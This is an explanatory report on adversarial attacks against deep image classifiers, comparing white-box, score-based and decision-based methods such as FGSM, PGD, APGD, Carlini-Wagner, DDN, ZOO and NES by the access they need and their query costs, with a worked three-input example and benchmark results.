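# Gradient-based, score-based and decision-based attacks on deep classifiers: what each needs to know and how many queries it takes

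## What the attacker can see, and how its effort is counted

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns the name of a class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations controlled by millions of numbers called weights, learned during training. A network that labels ordinary photographs very accurately can still mislabel one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early demonstrations of this kind of attack, on spam filters, to 2004. In 2013, research groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently worked out how to find the alterations by optimisation. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

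Developers and auditors now run such attacks themselves to measure how robust a classifier is. A successful attack shows that the classifier is vulnerable on that input, because anyone can check that the changed input fools it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because it might have succeeded with a better method, more information about the model or more attempts. A test result therefore means little until the tester states what information the attack had access to and how much effort it took.

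### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. By convention, each number lies between 0 and 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. These two sizes are common because researchers mostly test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in 10 classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

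The network turns this list into one raw number per class, the logit. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, writes the logit of class c for an input x as f_c(x). The softmax function converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest score. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the label is "cat".

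Each step from logits to scores to label loses information. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker cannot recover the logits from the scores. The differences between logits can be recovered, because the logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference of their logits. The label shows only which class has the largest logit, so it is "cat" for logits of 2, 1 and 0 and also for 2, 1.99 and 0.

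One such difference matters more to an attacker than any other. The margin is the logit of the correct class y minus the highest logit among the other classes:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y

In the example, the margin is 1. Some attacks compute it from scores instead, which gives 0.42 here, but the sign is the same either way. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted label changes, and the part around the region of the correct class is where the margin is zero.

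A picture's distance from the boundary depends on both its margin and the rate at which the margin changes with each input value. A picture with a margin of 1 may be very close to the boundary if the margin falls steeply in some direction, or far from it if the margin hardly changes whatever one does to the pixels. Attackers differ mainly in how they obtain these rates.

### What counts as a success

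*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines adversarial examples relative to an input x that the model classifies correctly. A second input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the model gives it a wrong label and it differs from x by no more than the perturbation bound ε, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

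The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 color picture by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 and an ℓ2 norm of about 19.4, while shifting one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both. A bound is therefore meaningless without its norm, and even under one norm the usual bounds vary. Yuan and colleagues set the ℓ∞ bound ε to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. A change of 0.2 is 51 of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen, which a viewer can easily notice.

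The definition assumes that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that do without the model's internals, makes this assumption explicit. If a change made a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label "dog" would be correct. Nobody can inspect every picture by hand, so a small bound on the change is a practical way to keep the content the same.

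An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, but a targeted attack must produce one label chosen beforehand, so a negative margin is not enough. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, therefore has the targeted attacker minimize a different quantity, the highest value among all classes except the target minus the value of the target class. This difference is negative only when the target class has the highest value.

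How much harder this is depends on the number of classes. Yuan and colleagues measured it by picking a correctly classified picture, a random target class, and a direction of change computed from some picture outside the target class. They then moved the first picture along that direction in 200 steps, with no perturbation bound, and checked whether the target label ever appeared. It did for 21% of directions on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet. The models differed as well as the number of classes, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it shows how hard it can be to reach one particular class among a thousand.

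### Three levels of access

A white-box attack has the model's architecture and weights, so it can run a picture forward through the network to get the logits, and it can also run a backward pass. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels, to compute the gradient, which is the list of rates at which a loss changes with each input value. A loss is any single number that the attacker wants to raise or lower, such as the margin. One backward pass computes all 150,528 rates. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, point out that the Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early and simple white-box attack, needs only one forward and one backward pass.

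A score-based attack can only send inputs and read the returned scores. The scores can show that a change lowered the margin from 0.42 to 0.40, but only after the attack queries the model with the changed input. A decision-based attack, or hard-label attack, reads only the label. Almost all of its queries return the same label as before, and it gains information only when the label changes.

This difference affects where the attacks start. According to Zheng and colleagues, a score-based attack usually starts from a correctly classified input and reduces the margin while keeping the perturbation within the bound ε. A decision-based attack starts from an input that is already misclassified, at any distance from the original image, and moves towards the original. Its early candidates all fool the model, but they don't count as adversarial examples because they still differ from the original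 by more than ε.

An attacker with more access can always run the attacks designed for less, because the weights are enough to compute the scores, and the highest score gives the label. An attacker with less access can't always run the attacks that need more, because for a given input, different scores can produce the same label and different weights can produce the same scores.

With many queries, an attacker can partly recover what a single answer hides. Scores at neighbouring inputs reveal roughly how fast the margin changes, and labels at many slightly noisy copies of a picture reveal roughly how stable its label is. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) even gives a method for recovering all the weights of a ReLU network, a common type, from labels alone, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. *Is the Hard-Label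 Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this holds in general. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the method until the attacker finds an input that switches it off, and finding one becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Large image classifiers are deep, so recovering their weights from labels looks hard.

Each level of access includes the information available at the levels below it, but an attack may not use that information well. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a setting in which the model returns its top label and that label's score. They then ran an existing decision-based attack in the same setting, and it mostly did better even though it ignored the score. Anyone who proposes an attack for one level of access should therefore compare it with the best attacks from the levels below.

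The field uses its terms loosely, which can mislead readers. "Black-box" usually covers both score-based and decision-based attacks, and often attacks that send the target no queries. "Soft-label" means score-based. NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST calls an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not that data "gray-box". This distinction hardly matters for making adversarial examples, because the gray-box attacker can still compute the gradient. This report therefore calls such attacks white-box.

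### Cases between the levels

Real services often return more than a bare label but less than the full set of scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes two such cases and presents attacks for both.

In one setting, the service returns scores for only the top k classes. In tests, Google's Cloud Vision service gave at most ten classes per picture, with confidence values that did not add up to 1. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed classifier, since a service with tens of thousands of labels has little reason to return them all. An untargeted attacker loses little information, because with two or more scores it can still calculate the margin while the correct class is on top. With only one score, if that score is a true probability p, the runner-up can have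 at most 1 − p, so the margin in scores is at least 2p − 1. A targeted attacker loses more, because it cannot see the target class's score or tell whether a change helped until that class enters the top k. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a picture of the target class and blending in the original.

Some services return a ranked list of labels without scores, as photo-tagging applications did. The attacker can use the target class's position in the list as a crude score. Moving from ninth to fourth is progress, but the attacker can't see changes that leave the order the same. When the list has only one entry, this is the decision-based setting. Ilyas and colleagues call both settings "label-only", so a reader has to check k, the number of labels returned, to know which one a result applies to.

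A third arrangement, the transfer attack, falls outside the ladder. The attacker computes the gradient of a surrogate model, a stand-in trained for the same task, instead of the target's. In the pure form, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines it, the attacker sends the target no queries while making the adversarial example, then submits it in the hope that it fools the target too. The gradient is exact only for the surrogate, so success depends on how similar the two models are, which the attacker may be unable to check. Sometimes there is no alternative. Suya and colleagues mention malware that must pass a victim's filter the first time it appears, with no chance to test the filter beforehand.

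Some attackers train their surrogate on the target's answers, and the queries that produced those answers count even if the attack itself then needs none. Others combine a surrogate with live queries to the target, and they need to report both.

### What an attack costs

A white-box attacker works on its own copy of the model, so its effort is computing time, naturally measured in forward and backward passes. Cinà and colleagues count passes because the number of steps is a poor measure of effort. One attack may use a forward and a backward pass per step, while another restarts several times or tunes its own settings as it runs. They call these passes "queries" and the limit on them a "query budget". These terms are unfortunate, since nobody else sees or charges for a pass on a private copy.

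For the other attackers, a query is one input sent to the target model and one answer received, so a batch of 100 pictures counts as 100 queries. Somebody else usually runs the target and may charge for queries. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of Clarifai's content filter, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 requests after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Time may be the tighter limit, since a million queries take nearly 28 hours at ten answers a second.

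The classifier's operator can also watch for long series of almost identical images, which query attacks send and ordinary customers rarely do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) states that decision-based attacks often take tens of thousands of queries, and proposes using the similarity between queries to detect attackers. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that Blacklight, a defence of this kind, detected none of their attacks.

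What an attacker can see of a model does not determine how many queries it can make. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where the weights stay hidden but the attacker can query as often as the machine allows. A service that returns full scores but accepts only 200 requests a day may well be harder to attack than one that returns only labels but accepts unlimited requests.

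The query count of an attack is the number of queries it used on one input, including those spent on finding a starting point and those that led nowhere. The query budget is the maximum it was allowed. The success rate is the share of tested inputs for which the attack found an adversarial example within both the perturbation bound and the query budget:

success rate(ε, Q) = inputs with an adversarial example within ε after at most Q queries ÷ inputs tested

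An attack's success rate depends on which pictures are counted. Yuan and colleagues test only pictures that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The formula of Cinà and colleagues covers the whole test set, so a picture that the model already gets wrong counts as a success with a change of zero. The ImageNet model that Yuan and colleagues attacked is right on 74.4% of pictures, so under that formula the success rate would be 25.6% before the attack had done anything.

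Average query counts can also be misleading, because testers usually compute them only over successful attacks. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-100, two attacks averaged 2,287 and 2,288 queries, but the first succeeded on 30.4% of inputs and the second on 3.0%.

### A classifier with three inputs

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the three levels easier to compare. It has three input values, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. Its margin is

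m(x) = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 − 0.6

The starting point is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.15, so the classifier labels it correctly. The perturbation bound is 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each value can move between 0.45 and 0.55. The decision boundary is the plane 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 = 0.6. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

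A white-box attacker knows the formula, including the coefficients 2, −1 and 0.5. A score-based attacker who queries the starting point receives scores of about 0.537 and 0.463. It can recover the margin of 0.15 from the logarithm of their ratio, but none of the coefficients. A decision-based attacker who makes the same query receives only the name of the correct class.

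## Testing a model with its own gradient

An attacker who knows the formula of the three-input classifier can fool it on the first attempt. The coefficients 2, −1 and 0.5 are the gradient of the margin, and their signs are (+, −, +). To lower the margin, the attacker moves each value by the full 0.05 in the direction opposite to its coefficient's sign, from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55, 0.45). The margin is then 0.9 − 0.55 + 0.225 − 0.6 = −0.025, so the classifier misclassifies the input.

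The perturbation bound allows a small cube around the starting point, and this is the only one of the cube's eight corners where the margin is negative. At the second-best corner, (0.45, 0.55, 0.55), the margin is still 0.025. Someone without the formula might try several corners before finding the right one, and a 224 by 224 color image has 2^150,528 corners to try. The gradient gives the right corner directly. In a deep network the coefficients change from point to point, so the corner it gives is only a good guess, and most white-box attacks are ways of improving on that guess.

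### What the tester needs

The first requirement is full access to the model, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume.

The tester also needs the preprocessing, which is everything done to a picture before the first layer, such as resizing, cropping and rescaling the pixel values. Rescaling changes how large a perturbation a given ε represents. For example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled the ImageNet model GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, which was one brightness step out of 255 on the network's internal scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same step is about 0.004.

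Finally, every operation between the pixels and the loss needs a usable derivative. The predicted label can't serve as the loss because almost any tiny change to the picture leaves it the same, so its derivative is zero. Attacks therefore compute a loss from the logits. A rounding step inside the model causes the same problem, and some defences make the gradient useless in other ways, so attacking these models requires different methods.

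An image file stores brightness in whole steps, so Carlini and Wagner round their final result. If the rounded picture no longer fools the model, they adjust one pixel value at a time until it does. Rounding matters little for a change of 0.1 per value but a great deal for the smallest changes they found, one of which altered only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### The price of a gradient

A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass because it uses the same weights. In a layer with n inputs, m outputs and a weight for every pair, the forward pass multiplies by each weight once, which makes n × m multiplications. The backward pass starts from the rates at which the loss changes with the m outputs and multiplies them by the same weights to get the rates for the n inputs, which takes another n × m. Computing the gradient therefore takes about as much computation as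 two forward passes, or about three if the software also computes the rates for the weights, as it does in training. It also takes more memory than a forward pass alone, because the backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate values.

The number of passes needed to compute the gradient by backpropagation doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Estimating it by changing one input value at a time would take 150,529 forward passes for an image with 150,528 input values. Attackers who see only the model's scores have to estimate the gradient from queries in some similar way.

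A single backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. An attack that uses the separate gradients of all the logits, a table known as the Jacobian, typically needs one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out that some well-known attacks need the whole table and that people largely overlook the computation this takes. Careless code can also add backward passes. Cinà and colleagues found software that computed the gradients of two logits separately, using two passes when one would have been enough.

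### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies the three-input calculation to a network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

L is a loss the attacker wants to increase, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1 or −1. If the loss is the negative of the margin, the formula gives the step to (0.45, 0.55, 0.45).

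For a linear classifier, no other change within the ℓ∞ bound lowers the margin more. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175 in the example. This sum grows with the number of inputs, although no single value moves by more than ε. Suppose a picture has 150,528 values, each with a coefficient of absolute size 0.001. Moving every value by 0.03 against the sign of its coefficient lowers the margin by about 4.5. Moving every value by 0.03 up or down at random typically changes the margin by about 0.012, because the effects nearly cancel.

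Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures at the same ε. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks are not linear all the way along the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different linear regions, and there was more non-linearity along this line than along random ones. The gradient at the starting point can therefore be a poor guide to the network's behavior at distance ε, even though following it often works. The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way.

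### Many small steps

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues took this approach in 2016 with a repeated version of FGSM, the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the idea standard under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step has the form

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π brings the result back to the nearest permitted picture. In the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each value to stay within ε of its original and between 0 and 1. In the ℓ2 norm, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and scales the total change down to length ε whenever it is longer.

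The extra steps don't help on the three-input classifier, because its gradient is the same everywhere and the projection returns every further step to the same corner. In a network the gradient varies with the input, so the extra steps let the attack change direction. With α = ε/4, the attack can reach the edge of the permitted region from the original picture in four steps and use the rest to move along it.

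PGD often starts from a random point within the bound, and a tester can repeat it from several. To study the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five pictures from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses for a given picture were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD.

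The experiment supports the conjecture for the loss and models they used, but the result may not carry over to other models or settings. As they acknowledged, it also can't rule out isolated better points. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces failures of PGD to its usual cross-entropy loss and fixed step size.

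### Choosing the loss

People usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, so it is the natural first choice for attacking them. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax score of the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weight p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_j for every other class j. For the picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the weights are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090.

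The weights shrink as the model becomes more confident. Multiplying all the logits by 200 changes no labels, but the score for "dog" falls to about 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero and the score for "cat" as exactly 1. All three weights are then zero, and so is the gradient. Croce and Hein found nearly the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

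The margin avoids this, since it is a plain difference of logits. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed dividing it by another difference:

DLR = −(f_y − max f_j) / (f_(1) − f_(3))

The maximum runs over the classes other than y, and f_(1) and f_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −1/2, and multiplying the logits by 200 doesn't change it. The DLR needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for the three-input classifier, which has fewer.

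To compare the losses, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With their own version of PGD, cross-entropy gave an average of 54.0%, the margin 49.5% and DLR 48.5%. The margin and DLR averages are close, but on individual models the margin did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. A tester who can run only one loss should probably not choose cross-entropy, though running two losses is safer.

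### A step size that adjusts itself

A large step explores the permitted region quickly but keeps jumping over good points, while a small one may settle near a mediocre point. The best size depends on the model, and the tester doesn't know it in advance. Auto-PGD (APGD), also from Croce and Hein, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls, so the tester sets only the number of steps.

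Each update adds some momentum. The attack computes an ordinary PGD step, takes 75% of that movement, adds 25% of the previous movement and projects the result. The attack also keeps a record of the best point so far. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

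After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best point found so far. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops from 2ε to ε. The long first interval leaves time to explore. In a longer run, the loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher, because the schedule stretches.

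Each APGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. The comparison is demanding because a tester running only one version of PGD wouldn't know which of the six to pick. Where APGD lost, it was mostly to the extreme step size of 2ε, on models with misleading gradients.

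A variant that Cinà and colleagues call APGD_t targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10 it can target all nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein also use nine targets on models with more classes and give each target 100 steps, so a full run takes 900 forward and 900 backward passes. They combine APGD with other attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

### Searching for the smallest change

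FGSM, PGD and APGD take ε as given and search for the highest loss within that distance of the original image. Minimum-distance attacks search for the closest image that the model misclassifies. One run of a minimum-distance attack gives the success rate at every ε, since the tester can count how many of the distances fall below it.

The difficulty is that "the model must err" is not a condition that gradient descent can handle directly. Christian Szegedy's group dealt with it in 2013 by adding up two terms, the size of the change and a loss, and minimising the total. Carlini and Wagner refined this approach in 2016. In the notation used here, their untargeted ℓ2 attack minimises

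‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(m(x′), −κ)

where m is the margin. With κ = 0 the second term vanishes as soon as the classifier errs, and a larger κ asks for a more confident error. A targeted attack replaces m by the corresponding difference for its target class. To keep every value between 0 and 1 without clipping, the attack sets x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On the three-input classifier, the attack stops short of the boundary if c is below about 0.057. At c = 0.02, it stops at a margin of 0.0975. If c is above the threshold, the attack in theory reaches the closest point on the boundary, (0.443, 0.529, 0.486), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.065, compared with 0.087 for the corner that FGSM reached. However, this boundary point breaks the ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, because x1 has moved by 0.057.

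In a real network, a c that is too large also causes problems, because the first steps then move towards any error, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, running thousands of steps for each value they try. They compared seven versions of the second term in targeted attacks on MNIST. With the tanh method and random target classes, the margin between logits succeeded every time with an average change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed an average change of 4.35, and three versions built from softmax scores succeeded in only 44% to 55% of attempts. They explain that some of these versions have a tiny gradient at the original picture and a gradient hundreds of thousands of times larger near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole attack.

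Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, got rid of c altogether. Their attack, DDN, keeps a radius, initially 1, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a chosen length and add it to the current change.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current picture already fools the model, and enlarge it by 5% if it doesn't.
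3. Rescale the change to the new radius, then clip and round the picture.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the radius according to the label. When the picture moves back and forth across the boundary, one enlargement and one reduction together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks. A hundred reductions in a row would bring the radius from 1 to 0.006, about the smallest change that an image file can record.

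Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the successful changes, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets. Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.4% of images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, full search for c | 1.396 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
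| Carlini-Wagner, one c, at most 100 steps | 1.592 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.986 (48) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

On ImageNet, the full Carlini-Wagner search took more than 35 hours, while DDN with 100 steps took less than ten minutes and found smaller perturbations. On MNIST, the full Carlini-Wagner search found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN. The short Carlini-Wagner runs did worse than DDN on every dataset, although Rony and colleagues had tuned the settings of those runs separately for each one.

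The choice of attack matters more on models that are hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST model on adversarial examples so that it would resist them, a method called adversarial training. Rony and colleagues tested this model at an ℓ2 bound of 1.5. Its robust accuracy was 93.1% against DeepFool, an older attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. It was 73.0% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 69.9% against DDN. The model classified 67.3% of the pictures correctly under all three attacks. A tester who had run only DeepFool would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

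### Steps, restarts and combinations

Testers report the number of steps more often than any other setting, but it is a weak indicator of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. The loss mostly levelled off early at a mediocre value, and APGD reached a higher one. Sheatsley and colleagues also ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, and the vast majority converged in fewer than 100. Testers can check for convergence by doubling the number of steps. If robust accuracy doesn't fall further, the attack has converged, though perhaps to a poor result.

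Restarts help when the outcome depends on the starting point. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the minimum-distance attack FAB, notes that restarts are especially useful against models trained for robustness. FAB restarts from a random point at half the distance of the best adversarial example so far, so later runs search closer to the original input. But every restart takes as many passes as the first run, so under a fixed limit on passes, five restarts leave each run a fifth of the steps.

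Sheatsley and colleagues treated all these settings as interchangeable and combined four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four step rules, random starts on or off, and the tanh method on or off. This gives 576 attacks, only eight of which were already known. No single attack was best at every size of change. On MNIST, the ranking of attacks under one norm was a poor guide to their ranking under another, and the tanh method, which Carlini and Wagner designed for ℓ2, made ℓ∞ attacks worse. The gains from new combinations could still be small. To bring an MNIST model below 1% accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, the best of them needed a bound only 8% smaller than APGD with the DLR loss did.

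### How close the attacks come to the best known result

Inventors of new attacks usually publish comparisons that favour them, on models and settings they chose themselves. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations from six public software libraries and the inventors' own code under the same conditions. Each may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per input, which allows 1,000 ordinary steps. After that the benchmark returns zero gradients, so the attack can finish without progressing further. The benchmark records the adversarial example closest to the original input from the whole run, whereas some software returns the last one even if an earlier one was closer.

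The benchmark compares distances, so attacks with a fixed ε need an extra search. It runs each of them about ten times per picture, doubling or halving ε until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, then narrowing the gap. All these runs must fit within the 2,000 passes.

The score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved on each picture. Plot robust accuracy against ε and let A be the area under this curve for the attack in question. Let A* be the area under the curve for the best known results, ε₀ the bound at which that second curve reaches zero, and ρ the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Then

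optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.10, A is 0.04 and A* is 0.03, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 83%. An attack that matches the best known result on every picture scores 100%, and one that never succeeds below ε₀ scores 0%. Closer adversarial examples may exist even when an attack scores 100%, because the best known result may not be the best possible one.

In the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, APGD_t scored 97.6%, APGD 97.5% and the basic iterative method 94.6%, averaged over five models. On ImageNet, APGD_t scored highest, at 99.2%. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10, although the benchmark let it try many values of ε. Even with no limit on the size of the change, it failed on 2.4% of inputs, since it can only move along one line. It takes only about 60 passes per image, compared with about 1,200 for APGD_t. Its failures are especially weak evidence that a model is robust. In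 the ℓ2 norm, DDN came first on both datasets.

None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones normalised the gradient so that its length did not determine the step length. These results agree with the reasoning behind APGD and DDN, though the benchmark didn't vary these features one at a time.

The same attack can score very differently in different software. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all input values, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the library ART scored about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller bounds. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats this warning and names APGD and DDN among the few attacks that consistently did best. This summary covers the same 102 implementations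 and adds no new ranking, but an online leaderboard accepts later attacks.

An even more surprising gap appeared on ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, where APGD scored 97% in the library AdvLib and 39.1% in its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because on CIFAR-10 the original code did slightly better than AdvLib (97.5% against 96.2%), and the two losses differed by only about 5 points in Croce and Hein's averages. Whatever the cause, a tester should name the software, its version and the loss as well as the attack, and should try a second implementation before reporting that a model resists.

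## Testing a model through its scores

A score-based attacker knows the three-input classifier's margin at the starting point but needs more queries to learn which way to move. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, describes two common ways of using the returned scores. The attacker can estimate the gradient from them and then take the same steps as a white-box attack. It can also skip the gradient estimate, try a change and keep it if the model's score for the correct class falls. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), both kinds of attack typically stop when the margin turns negative or the query budget runs out.

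### Estimating one rate at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on models whose weights they treated as hidden. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function and never its derivatives. To estimate how fast a loss L changes with input value i, the attack queries two pictures that differ from the current one only in that value:

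ĝ_i = ( L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

Here adding e_i raises value i by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, and h is 0.0001. On the three-input classifier, with h = 0.01 for easier arithmetic, raising x1 by h gives a margin of 0.17 and lowering it by h gives 0.13. Dividing the difference, 0.04, by 2h, or 0.02, gives 2, the coefficient of x1. Recovering all three coefficients takes six queries, two for each input.

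Chen and colleagues computed the loss from the logarithms of the scores. They found this essential because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all of the score to one class.

This method needs more queries as pictures get larger. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 input values, so one full two-sided estimate takes 536,406 queries. At ten queries a second, that is nearly 15 hours, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Comparing each changed picture with the unchanged one would roughly halve the number of queries but make the estimate less accurate.

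ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random in each round, estimates their rates with 256 queries and updates only those values. On ImageNet it also searches for a small noise picture, which it enlarges to full size before adding it to the original. The noise picture is 32 by 32 pixels at first, which leaves 3,072 values to search. For difficult pictures the attack later switches to noise pictures of 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 pixels, and it concentrates on the regions where the noise has changed most.

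In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on every picture, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack it adapts. On Inception-v3, with a limit of 1,500 rounds (about 384,000 queries) per picture, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures, but the changes were about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Chen and colleagues also made the network label a bagel as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the gradual enlargement of the noise picture.

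### Random directions in opposite pairs

Changing one value at a time yields very little information per query. Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values at once, in random directions, using a general method called natural evolution strategies (NES). For each direction u, the attack queries x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number. The difference between the two losses shows how fast the loss changes along u. The estimate multiplies each direction by its own rate of change and averages over n pairs:

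ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [ ( L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i) ) / 2σ ] · u_i

Directions along which the loss changes quickly get more weight. Over many pairs, the parts of the directions unrelated to the gradient tend to cancel.

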